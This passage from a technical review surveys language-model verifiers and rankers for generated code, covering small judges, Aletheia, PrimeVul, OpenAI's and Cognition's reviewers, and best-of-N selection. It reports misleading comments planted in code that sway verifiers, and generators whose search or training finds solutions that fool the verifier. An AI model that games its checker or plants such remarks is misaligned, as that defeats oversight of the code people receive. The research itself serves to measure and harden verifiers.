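For comparison, they trained RankEF, a 2024 ranker built on CodeT5+, a 770-million-parameter model of the older T5 type. RankEF is also trained on descriptions of what happened when each program ran. This extra information did not significantly help the four newer judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the tests as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

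| Judge | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 0.5 billion | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| CodeT5+ (RankEF after training) | 0.77 billion | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 billion | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | not public | 0.54 | not trained |

Without training, the two smallest models each gave the same verdict on every solution. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model. The comparison favours Qwen, because only Qwen had trained on solutions by the same five generators.

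Training mostly made the judges stricter. The Llama judge accepted 48% of wrong solutions before training and 8% after, but it also rejected more correct ones. About 30% of the test solutions were correct, so a kappa of 0.46 means the trained Llama judge accepted only about half of the correct solutions. By the same calculation, the Qwen judge accepted about 70% of correct solutions and 13% of wrong ones.

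Crupi and colleagues inspected 223 of the 528 wrong solutions that the Qwen judge had accepted. Of these, 60% had an error in the algorithm, 11% failed to check for a null (a missing value), and 6% assigned the wrong value to a variable. Finding an algorithmic error often requires working out what the code computes, and a judge that answers in one token has little opportunity to do that. A missing null check is a bug only if the function can receive a null, which the description may not specify.

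### Choosing the best of ten programs

The researchers then used the Qwen judge to pick the best of 10 answers to each of 145 new tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of a single answer from a larger model in the generator's family.

| Generator | One attempt | RankEF choosing | Qwen 3B choosing | Larger relative, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 44.7% | 42.9% (33B) |
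| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 42.4% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36.1% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.7% (32B) |
| Phi-4 mini (4B) | 20.0% | 33.1% | 40.6% | 31.6% (15B) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.9% | 43.0% | 47.2% | 54.3% (27B) |

The judge has to choose between solutions to the same task, so the improvements of 5 to 21 points over a single attempt show that it can tell better programs from worse ones.

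For each of the five generators, the 3-billion-parameter judge did 4 to 8 points better than RankEF. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge, which is smaller than RankEF, beat it by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. A newer model can match the older ranker with fewer parameters, but most of the improvement came from using the larger judge.

When paired with the judge, three of the five small generators clearly beat larger models from the same families. DeepSeek Coder's lead was not statistically significant, and Gemma lost. Gemma tended to repeat the same solution, so the judge had fewer distinct solutions to choose from.

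Using a small generator and judge saves on hardware rather than computation. Crupi and colleagues estimate that the pair needs about $600 of graphics cards, compared with $17,500 for a model of around 30 billion parameters. By the 2P rule, writing ten solutions with a 3-billion-parameter model and reading them with another takes roughly twice as much computation as writing one solution with the 32-billion-parameter model. The small models also took longer, at 20 seconds per task on a $1,000 card, compared with 7 seconds for the larger model on its own hardware.

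Adding a second and third judge did not help much, and with the Qwen generator it lowered accuracy from 52.1% to about 50%. Weaver gained a lot from combining verifiers, but its verifiers came from many sources. These three judges were trained on the same labels and may have learned the same mistakes.

The Qwen judge's confidence was more useful than extra judges. Its high-confidence verdicts were right more often, so a developer could use only those and leave the remaining programs to someone else. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, about 7% of programs get no verdict from the Qwen judge and 25% get none from the Llama judge.

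### A ranker smaller than its generator

In that experiment, the judge was about as large as the generators or larger. *Iterative Self-Training for Code Generation via Reinforced Re-Ranking* (Sorokin, Sedykh and Malykh, 2025) paired a 6.7-billion-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter ranker, both from the DeepSeek-Coder family. The ranker learned from correct and incorrect contest solutions, including pairs chosen to differ by as few characters as possible. Such pairs make it harder for the ranker to succeed by recognising the general style of a good program.

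On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the generator alone solved 65.4%, and the generator and ranker together solved 69.9%. An older method, which also shows the ranker what happened when each program ran, reached 69.4% with models of the same sizes. The half-point difference is at most about five of MBPP's 974 problems, so the small ranker did about as well by reading alone, at least on short programs. The ranker may not account for the whole 4.5-point improvement, because the newer method also gives the generator extra training.

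A second benchmark is less informative because Sorokin and colleagues describe the 1.3-billion-parameter model as the ranker in one place and as the generator in another. On problems in eight programming languages, the two models together solved 67.1%, while the larger model alone solved 66.1% and the smaller one 48.4%. So either a small ranker added one percentage point to a large generator's score, or a large ranker added almost 19 points to a small generator's score.

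### Aletheia: three sizes, four tests

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) ran the most systematic experiment on verifier size. In *Aletheia*, they trained verifiers of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, most of them built from reasoning models, to pick the correct program from a short list.

1. Open generators write 50 solutions to each contest problem, in Python, C++ and Java. A computer runs each solution on about 25 tests and records the share that it passes.
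2. The researchers put together lists of two to five solutions to the same problem by the same generator. Exactly one solution in each list passes every test.
3. The verifier reads the problem and the list, reasons in writing, and names the solution it thinks is correct.

A verifier that guessed would be right 32% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The lists also prevent a verifier from scoring better by recognising easy problems or the style of a good generator.

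The training lists contained solutions written by generators with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong solutions failed at least half of their tests. The test sets used new problems, and three of them also differed from the training lists in another way.

| Test set | Change from training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | New problems only | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Strong | Generators of 27 to 70 billion parameters | 46% | 67% | 84% |
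| Hard | Wrong solutions pass 70% to 90% of tests | 41% | 53% | 67% |
| Adversarial | Changes that make wrong programs look right, or right ones wrong | 41% | 65% | 84% |

Larger verifiers were much more accurate on every set. The smallest was well above chance on the held-out problems, but its accuracy on the other sets would be too low for most uses.

The stronger generators lowered accuracy by only about five points on average, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept the wrong solutions equally bad, so that all of them failed at least half of the tests. Their result shows that a verifier can handle a stronger generator's style. In ordinary use, a stronger generator would probably also make subtler mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found. That would explain why their verifiers missed many more errors when the generator was stronger.

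The hard set is a closer test of subtle mistakes, and even the largest verifier's score fell from 88% to 67% on it. A program that passes 80% of its tests has most of the right structure and may fail only on unusual inputs. None of the test sets contained nearly correct programs written by strong generators, though a verifier for a good coding model would probably check such programs most often.

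Picking from a list is also easier than judging one program. Exactly one answer is right, so the verifier can pick the program it rates least likely to be wrong without determining whether that program works. These percentages are therefore not comparable with a TPR or TNR.

The verifiers also did well in a more realistic test. A 7-billion-parameter generator wrote 16 solutions to each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and the verifiers chose among them. Choosing at random would have solved 15.6% of the problems, and choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have solved 26.2%. With the best training method, the 14-billion-parameter verifier reached 24.8%, which is 87% of the possible improvement over random choice. The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 22.8%, or 68%, and the smallest reached 19.9%, or 41%. Each score is uncertain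 by about 2.5 points, so these shares are approximate.

It is less clear whether these verifiers can judge programs they could not write. The best of them started from reasoning models, which may be better at contest problems than the older generators whose programs they judged. Venkatkrishna and colleagues did not measure how many of the problems the verifiers could solve. The verifiers could also write up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning during training, while the programs averaged 200 to 300 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter verifier that used all 16,000 would need more than twice the computation that a 70-billion-parameter generator needs to write five programs.

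### Which training ingredients mattered

The full training method uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The verifier writes 16 responses to each list. Each response scores 1 if it names the right program, 0 if it names a wrong one and −1 if it breaks the required format. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers removed the method's three compute-intensive parts one at a time: long reasoning before the verdict, on-policy training (where the verifier learns from responses it has just written instead of from a fixed collection), and learning from wrong responses as well as right ones. The table gives the average accuracy over the four test sets.

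| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| Short reasoning | 35% | 50% | 54% |
| Fixed collection of responses | 21% | 56% | 74% |
| Right responses only | 32% | 53% | 67% |

Long reasoning mattered most for the largest verifier. Removing it lowered the score by 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 26 at 14 billion. The short-reasoning verifiers also started from ordinary Qwen models instead of reasoning models, which may explain part of the drop, but most of it came from the limit on reasoning length. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues raised the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the smallest verifier gained about 2 points and the largest gained nearly 12. Long reasoning also helped on the hard set at every size, as expected if finding a subtle bug requires following the code and not just recognising a familiar mistake.

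On-policy training shows the opposite pattern. Replacing it with a fixed collection lowered the score by 23 points at the smallest size and 7 at the largest. Much of the loss at the smallest size came from responses that never reached a verdict. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the fixed collection gave a readable answer only 43% of the time, and the researchers counted every other response as wrong. About 49% of its readable answers were right, which is no worse than with the full method. It may have finished mostly on the easier lists, so this does not prove it was equally good at finding bugs. But on-policy training may have helped the small verifier mainly by teaching it to finish.

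Learning from wrong responses added 12 to 13 points at every size. Without wrong responses, training also became unstable for the larger verifiers, and their rewards levelled off or fell.

A verifier used as a training reward should also rank wrong programs by how close they are to correct, because the generator has to learn from those differences. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had their verifiers compare every pair in a list of programs, then measured how well the resulting order matched the share of tests each program passed. On a scale where 0 is an uninformative order and 1 is a perfect one, the largest verifier scored 0.60 on the held-out set and 0.31 on the hard set. The smallest scored 0.27 and 0.09.

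At the largest size, the full method costs $37 per training step, or about $29,000 for all 781 steps. Using the fixed collection cuts the total to about $5,500 and loses 7 points on average, but none on the hard set. Extra computation after training could not make up for leaving out parts of the method. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts usually improved accuracy only slightly.

### Bugs or their surroundings

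A model can score well on a bug benchmark by learning which programs tend to contain bugs, without finding the bugs. Functions that copy memory, for example, contain more security flaws than functions that format dates. A detector that flagged all memory-copying code would look competent, but it would still flag the code after someone fixed it.

Benchmarks can greatly overstate how well models detect vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit. For *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), Ding, Fu and colleagues built a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. They labelled functions more carefully, removed duplicates, and tested models on newer code than the models had trained on. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the vulnerable functions and raises few false alarms. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 68% on an older dataset and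 3% on PrimeVul. When models had to distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version, even GPT-4 did about as well as guessing.

The code rankers passed a stricter test than the older vulnerability benchmarks, because they had to choose between solutions to the same task. In Aletheia the solutions also came from the same generator. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained by Venkatkrishna and colleagues picked the correct program in 73% of pairs from RunBugRun, a separate dataset of correct and buggy programs. It scored 80% on pairs like those it was trained on, and guessing would score 50%. So some of what it learned about bugs carried over to programs from another source.

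Another way to expose shortcuts is to change how a program looks without changing what it does. For example, renaming every variable removes many of the beacons that experts use. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Haroon and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, as evidence that even large models that predict how code will behave remain sensitive to such changes.

They also tried twelve changes of their own on untrained reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They counted how often each change made a model switch its choice between two programs, and what share of the switches went to the wrong program. A share of 50% means the change favoured neither program. Renaming the variables, functions and classes of the correct program gave 56%, and compressing its code gave 51%. Adding a statement that the correct program was incorrect gave 76%, and claiming that the wrong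 program was the contest's official solution gave 73%.

Remarks about the code thus misled these models more easily than unfamiliar names did, though a human expert could ignore such remarks. The larger untrained models were no better at ignoring them. When the correct program carried a statement that it was wrong, 60% of the 7-billion-parameter model's switches were to the wrong program, compared with 86% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

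The adversarial test set used the six most misleading changes, all remarks or comments. After the full training, these changes lowered the 14-billion-parameter verifier's score by 4 points, the 7-billion-parameter one's by 10 and the smallest one's by 9. With reasoning limited to 4,000 tokens, the smallest verifier did slightly worse than guessing. Training verifiers of that size on altered programs did not solve the problem either, as the best one reached only 34%.

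Because renaming and compression were not among those six, the adversarial scores don't show how the trained verifiers would handle code that breaks convention. The nearest equivalent to Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment would be to rename and rearrange the programs in the hard set. If accuracy dropped to chance, the verifiers would be relying on familiar patterns; if it held, on what the code does.

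## Reviewing code with repository access and execution

The verifiers in the previous section read a task description and one self-contained program. Programmers mostly review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a large codebase. The reviewer sees a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes. A diff often leaves out information needed to tell whether the change is correct. For example, the `sorted(set(names))` function is a bug only if code elsewhere relies on the original order of the names.

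### What a diff leaves out

The missing information may be in distant files. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new setting that switches a program's output from timestamps to fractions. Each changed file is internally consistent. To find the bug, a reviewer has to follow the values through three files and notice where the files' assumptions differ.

Other faults depend on what happens when the program runs. In another of their examples, a program locks a list so that nothing else can change it, then calls a function that may try to lock the same list. If it does, the function waits for the lock while the program waits for the function, and neither can continue.

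The reviewer may also not know what the author intended. Sorting the customer names might be a mistake or the purpose of the change, and the code looks the same either way.

Human reviewers struggle with the same gaps. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and found that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing. Finding bugs was the main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about bugs than people expected. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also identifies comprehension as the main challenge, and reports that reviewers are frequently confused when the reason for a change is missing. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) says that reviewers may easily spot obvious errors in the changed lines, but find it much harder to judge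 effects elsewhere or to tell whether the change does everything requested.

Repository access lets a reviewer read files elsewhere in the codebase, and running the code shows how it behaves. Its intended behavior is harder to work out, although documentation and existing tests give clues.

### From a changed line to a comment

Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI's code reviewer, which is an agent, a language model that can use tools. It can search the whole repository and run code. Suppose a pull request replaces an older function for removing duplicates with `sorted(set(names))`. An agent like this could review the change as follows.

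1. It reads the diff and notices that the old function kept the names in their original order, while the new one sorts them.
2. It forms a hypothesis, namely that some other code needs the original order.
3. It searches the repository for every use of the function and finds one that gives a discount to the first 100 names.
4. It writes a short test with customers who did not register in alphabetical order, runs it, and sees the discount go to the wrong people.
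5. It reports the bug. If it had found no code that depends on the order, it would have stayed silent.

Checking code can take less work than writing it here because the reviewer only has to test a few specific suspicions, while the author may have had to try many approaches.

Trębacz and colleagues also give a rule for the last step. A comment costs the programmer time even when it is right, so the reviewer should make the comments with the highest expected value:

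$$P(\text{correct})\cdot C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\cdot C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here C_saved is the cost that catching the bug avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong comment does. The value is positive when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

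Suppose checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing another 20. A bug that would waste five hours later is then worth reporting if the reviewer is more than about 9% sure of it, while one that would waste 15 minutes requires about 86% confidence. A typo that would waste five minutes is never worth reporting, because checking the comment takes longer than that. Trębacz and colleagues also note that pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook may do more harm than good, even if the comment is correct. Developers can give the reviewer written instructions to report only the most critical and certain faults, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between.

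The rule works only if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. It also assumes that the reviewer knows what the author wanted. Automated checks during training can use extra information about the task, but a deployed reviewer often has to work from an incomplete specification.

### What OpenAI measured

Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff and perhaps some surrounding code. OpenAI's forerunner to this reviewer, CriticGPT, was released in June 2024 and criticised code written by ChatGPT. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods, but that its design suited simpler tasks and was not practical to deploy. The new reviewer adds reasoning, tools, access to the repository, and targets for speed and accuracy.

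In one comparison of reviewers, people assessed comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Repository access and execution together helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. The reported results don't separate the effect of reading more files from the effect of running code.

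In deployment, the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on model-written code, though they acknowledge that the two sets may differ in other ways.

A code change is only indirect evidence of a real bug. An author might accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument, or ignore a real bug that seems unimportant. The figures also don't measure what the reviewer missed, including any bugs in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that it passed without comment.

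In a separate experiment, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do and tested it on bugs that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with little reasoning. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate, which matters for deciding when to comment.

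The reviewer's recall, the share of known bugs it found, was consistently higher on human-written code than on Codex-written code. It also fell faster on Codex-written code as the computation budget shrank. This may be because Codex had already removed the bugs that a quick check would catch, or because the reviewer misses the same kinds of bugs that Codex does.

The reviewer and generator are the same underlying model, so the experiment is evidence that checking code can take less computation than writing it, but not that a smaller model could do the checking. A smaller reviewer might need far more reasoning to find the same bugs, or might not find them at all.

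### SWE-check: a specialised bug-finder

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the code editor Windsurf, claims that its smaller reviewer, SWE-check, rivals frontier models. SWE-check looks for bugs in a programmer's current changes when the programmer presses a key. All the results come from Cognition and its training partner, Applied Compute, which published its own account in *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026).

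The companies started from an open model and trained it by reinforcement learning on changes that had introduced bugs into public code. The model could explore the repository as it stood after each change, and it reported the bugs it found. An automatic check compared these with the bugs that later pull requests had fixed, so a real bug that nobody had fixed yet would count as a false alarm.

Feng and colleagues compared the specialised model SWE-check with Claude Opus 4.6 using F1, the same measure as in the PrimeVul tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. On new examples from the same source as the training data, SWE-check trailed by 0.09 before training and matched Opus afterwards. On bugs from Cognition's own codebase, training reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.29.

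SWE-check's size relative to Opus 4.6 is unknown. Neither company gives SWE-check's parameter count or names the open model, and Anthropic has not published the size of Opus 4.6. The companies say that SWE-check is ten times faster, but that doesn't show how large it is, because it runs on specialised hardware from the chip company Cerebras and its training rewarded it for writing less.

The training reward shows how hard it is to balance missed bugs against false alarms. Early versions, trained to do well on F1, flagged many harmless changes. Feng and colleagues therefore switched to a measure that gives more weight to precision P, the share of reported bugs that are real, than to recall R:

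$$F_{\beta} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

This measure applies to a whole set of examples, but training needs a reward for each one. They used a linear approximation of the measure around the model's starting performance, which gave a reward of P/2 + R. This gives recall twice the weight of precision, even though the measure favours precision, because the model was missing so many bugs at the start that finding more of them was the fastest way to improve. The slope of the measure with respect to P, divided by its slope with respect to R, is 4R²/P². This ratio is one half in the reward, so recall started at about 35% of precision. If a change had no known bugs, the model earned the full reward by reporting none.

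Trials inside the company also showed why a reviewer needs repository access. One version kept reporting bugs that it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The developers gave it tools for finding definitions and uses, then retrained it.

The need to respond quickly limits how much a reviewer can check. Applied Compute recorded how soon users did something else after starting a review, and in about half of 538 cases they did so within five seconds. When the companies rewarded speed from the start, the model learned to give quick, shallow reviews that missed real bugs. They got better results by first training it to find bugs and then training it to work faster.

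### Finding inputs on which programs disagree

Running code can also reduce what a verifier needs to know. A test consists of an input and an expected output. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* that the output is often harder to obtain, because working it out may require solving the problem. But if each input has only one correct output, running two programs on the same input and getting different outputs proves that at least one program is wrong, even if the verifier doesn't know the correct output.

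Suppose ten programs are meant to return the largest number in a list, and four of them start their running maximum at zero. On most lists, all ten agree. On a list of negative numbers, the four faulty programs return zero and the other six return the right answer. A majority vote over outputs then identifies the correct programs. If seven of the ten had the fault, the same vote would choose a wrong program.

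In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to find such inputs. It reads a contest problem and two candidate programs, runs experiments on them, and writes a short program that generates a test input. During training, it scored 1 if the candidates' outputs differed, 0 if they matched, and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules. At test time, the method runs every candidate on all the inputs and selects the one whose output is most often in the largest group of matching outputs.

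The table gives accuracy on five sets of contest problems. Qwen3-235B wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The reward model is general-purpose, has 8 billion parameters, and reads the code without running it.

| Problems | One attempt | Reward model choosing | Vote on random inputs | Vote on the verifier's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 73.6% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 74.9% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
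| OJBench | 37.1% | 34.9% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 34.4% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from running the programs at all, since even random inputs help. The trained verifier adds another 2 to 6 points. The reward model is a weak baseline because it wasn't trained specifically on contest code, so the table doesn't show how a code ranker like those in Aletheia would compare.

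The verifier has 30 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as the generator. Training mattered more than size. With 64 inputs per problem, the untrained 30-billion and 235-billion-parameter models did the verifier's job about equally well, reaching 78.8% and 79.5% on LiveCodeBench, while the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier reached 82.4%. But some of its skill comes from the larger model, because it was first trained on about 60,000 of that model's successful searches.

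It may also save computation. For each token, the verifier uses about 3 billion of its parameters and the generator about 22 billion. If one search for an input takes as many tokens as one solution, the 512 searches behind the table use slightly more computation than writing the 64 solutions. But with 64 searches, the verifier would use about 14% as much computation as the generator, and its accuracy was only 0.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 points lower on OJBench than with 512.

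This is some of the best evidence that a verifier can be useful even when it is much smaller than its generator. But the vote decides which program is right, so the verifier doesn't have to, and the vote depends on the generator being right often enough.

The same search can expose errors in a benchmark. Ma and colleagues found an input on which two programs gave 159 and 167, although both had passed all of the benchmark's tests.

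Execution can still help a system that needs the expected output. Lee and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write several programs for a problem, ran them on a test input, and took the most common output as the expected output. If fewer than 80% of the programs agreed, the model wrote new programs for that input. With the resulting tests, the system picked the best of five candidates 62% of the time on each of two sets of short Python problems. When the model instead reasoned out each expected output in words, the figure was 42%.

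### A few tests before the ranker

A developer may have tests but not enough time or compute to run all of them on every candidate program. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tried running a few tests first, then using a small ranker to choose among the programs that passed. The rankers were discriminative verifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives results on contest problems, with 64 candidates per problem from a 7-billion-parameter generator.

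| Method | Accuracy | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6% | 64,778 |
| 1.5B ranker alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Ten tests, then 0.5B ranker | 17.5% | 73 |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B ranker | 18.1% | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7% | 3 |

The ten tests provide most of the improvement. Adding the larger ranker raises accuracy by only one point and nearly halves the speed. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the ranker helps a little more, raising accuracy from 25.8% to 28.1%, compared with 32.0% for the full set of tests. Orlanski and colleagues report that, averaged over their experiments, filtering first was 11.6 times as fast as running every test and lost 8.3% in accuracy.

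The rankers missed small slips that a test catches immediately. In Python, `7 / 2` gives 3.5 and `7 // 2` gives 3, and using the wrong operator can break a program that otherwise looks right. This mistake appeared in 2.9% of all candidates and 3.4% of the ranker's top 16, so the ranker evidently did not penalise it.

The filter relies on tests with known correct outputs, which the benchmarks supplied, so it can't replace a verifier where no tests exist. Running the tests also took few resources because each program was a single file. Orlanski and colleagues expect rankers to be most useful when even a partial test requires a lot of resources, for example when each run involves setting up a software environment, but they didn't test this.

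### Combining tests with reading

In a real codebase, a verifier usually has to write its own tests for each problem. Chapter 8 of *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) compares such a verifier with one that only reads. A 32-billion-parameter agent wrote 26 candidate fixes for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A second model of the same size wrote ten tests per task, and each fix scored one point for every test it passed. The verifier that only read was a 14-billion-parameter model. It was given the task, the fix and the record of how the agent had produced it, and it estimated the probability that the fix was correct.

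| Way of choosing a fix | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Reading only | 42.8% |
| Generated tests | 43.7% |
| Both together | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice (Pass@26) | 64.4% |

The two verifiers did about equally well but failed for different reasons. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could separate the best correct fix from the best wrong one, so ties were common. Many tests did not reproduce the original bug, and many others failed even on a correct fix, usually because the test was faulty. On a few tasks, about a tenth of the tests favoured wrong fixes over correct ones.

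The reading verifier rarely gave fixes tied scores, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its own work. When Jain gave it only the finished fix, its result dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case it accepted a wrong fix, and its attention was mostly on passages where the agent said the fix worked.

The combined method first discards the half of the fixes that the reading verifier scores lowest, which also limits the harm from misleading tests. It then adds the two scores. Since the test score is a whole number and the reading score lies between 0 and 1, the reading score mainly breaks ties. The method also removes fixes that break more of the project's existing tests than others. Together, these steps achieve about 55% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, compared with about 30% for either verifier alone.

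Another way to combine them is to show the reading model the test results before it judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, which studies a language for designing circuits. Accuracy fell because the judge mostly followed the tests. They got better results by keeping the test results and the judge's verdicts separate until the final choice. Their judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, sometimes gave different verdicts on programs that behaved identically, so they grouped such programs and gave each group one score. Across nine code-generating models, including GPT-5, this method raised average accuracy from 54% to 65% on one benchmark and from 53% to 68% on another.

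### Automated reviewers and experienced engineers

None of these experiments measures whether an automated reviewer finds more bugs than an experienced engineer. The largest study of automated and human review in practice, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), is about speed and working habits instead. It covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects, from before and after each project began to use AI reviewers.

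The study measured how many days a decision took per thousand lines of changed code, and looked for six warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. In projects that adopted AI agents, whether gradually or quickly, reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents were faster than reviews by people alone. But most combinations that included an AI reviewer showed more warning signs.

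Both measures are hard to interpret. Dividing review time by the size of the change makes reviews of large changes look efficient. A 100-line change that takes one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change that takes two days counts as two. In the same projects, reviews involving agents were associated with larger changes. One of the warning signs is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An automated tool that reviews everything meets this condition regardless of how good its comments are.

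Zhong and colleagues did not count the bugs that reviewers caught or missed. OpenAI's figures of 46% and 53% don't compare reviewers either, since both cover comments from the same automated reviewer and differ only in who wrote the code. A direct comparison would give engineers and an automated reviewer the same pull requests with known bugs, the same repository access and a fixed amount of time, then count the bugs each found and the false alarms each raised.

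## What happens when the generator improves or searches against the verifier

An operator usually measures a verifier's error rates once, on solutions from one generator. Those rates can become misleading even if the verifier doesn't change. The operator may switch to a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot, or draw many more samples from the old one and keep the highest-scoring solution. A developer may also train the generator to write whatever the verifier accepts. In each case, the mistakes the verifier misses can make up a larger share of the solutions the user receives.

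### A stronger generator with subtler errors

The verifier in the first section's example had a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, and its generator was right 40% of the time. Suppose a new generator is right 60% of the time, but its errors are subtler, so the verifier's TNR falls to 0.5.

| Per 100 solutions | Old generator, TNR 0.8 | New generator, TNR 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 36 | 54 |
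| Wrong and accepted | 12 | 20 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are correct | 75% | 73% |
| Verifier gain | 35 points | 13 points |

The new generator is much better, yet the accepted solutions are slightly less reliable. It helps to write the result as odds, the number of correct accepted solutions for each wrong one:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The first factor, which describes the generator, grows 2.25-fold here, while the second, which describes the verifier, shrinks 2.5-fold. The two changes would cancel if the TNR were 0.55.

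Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's errors, which makes a fall like this plausible, but the extra misses won't always outweigh the generator's improvement. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the opposite with unit tests as the verifier. They took programs that passed the original tests of two sets of short Python problems and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the hidden tests. One possible reason for the difference is that a test runs the program, so looking plausible doesn't help a mistake pass, as it can with a learned verifier that only reads the program.

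### Why best-of-N eventually selects the verifier's mistakes

As the first section showed, drawing more samples until the verifier accepts one doesn't make the accepted solution more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that a weak model can't match a strong one this way if its accepted solutions are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts. Many of the models they tested could not have matched GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

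With best-of-N, accuracy can eventually fall as N grows. Suppose one solution in 20 is correct, and one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct solution. The system then succeeds only if its sample includes a correct solution and none of these misleading ones.

| Solutions sampled | At least one correct | At least one misleading | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 40% |
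| 100 | 99% | 10% | 90% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 96% | 4% |

After about 100 samples, at least one is almost always correct, so further samples mostly add chances to find a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. A verifier with a very low false positive rate can therefore still fail under a large search.

Cobbe and colleagues observed a much milder decline in 2021. With their 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on grade-school problems rose up to 400 samples and then fell. They attributed the decline to larger searches being more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". They got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

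Random errors are enough to do serious damage. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping some of a perfect grader's verdicts. The test was at a scale of about one billion parameters, with 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school problems.

| Way of choosing among 32 answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
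| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| One answer, no choice | 20.9% |

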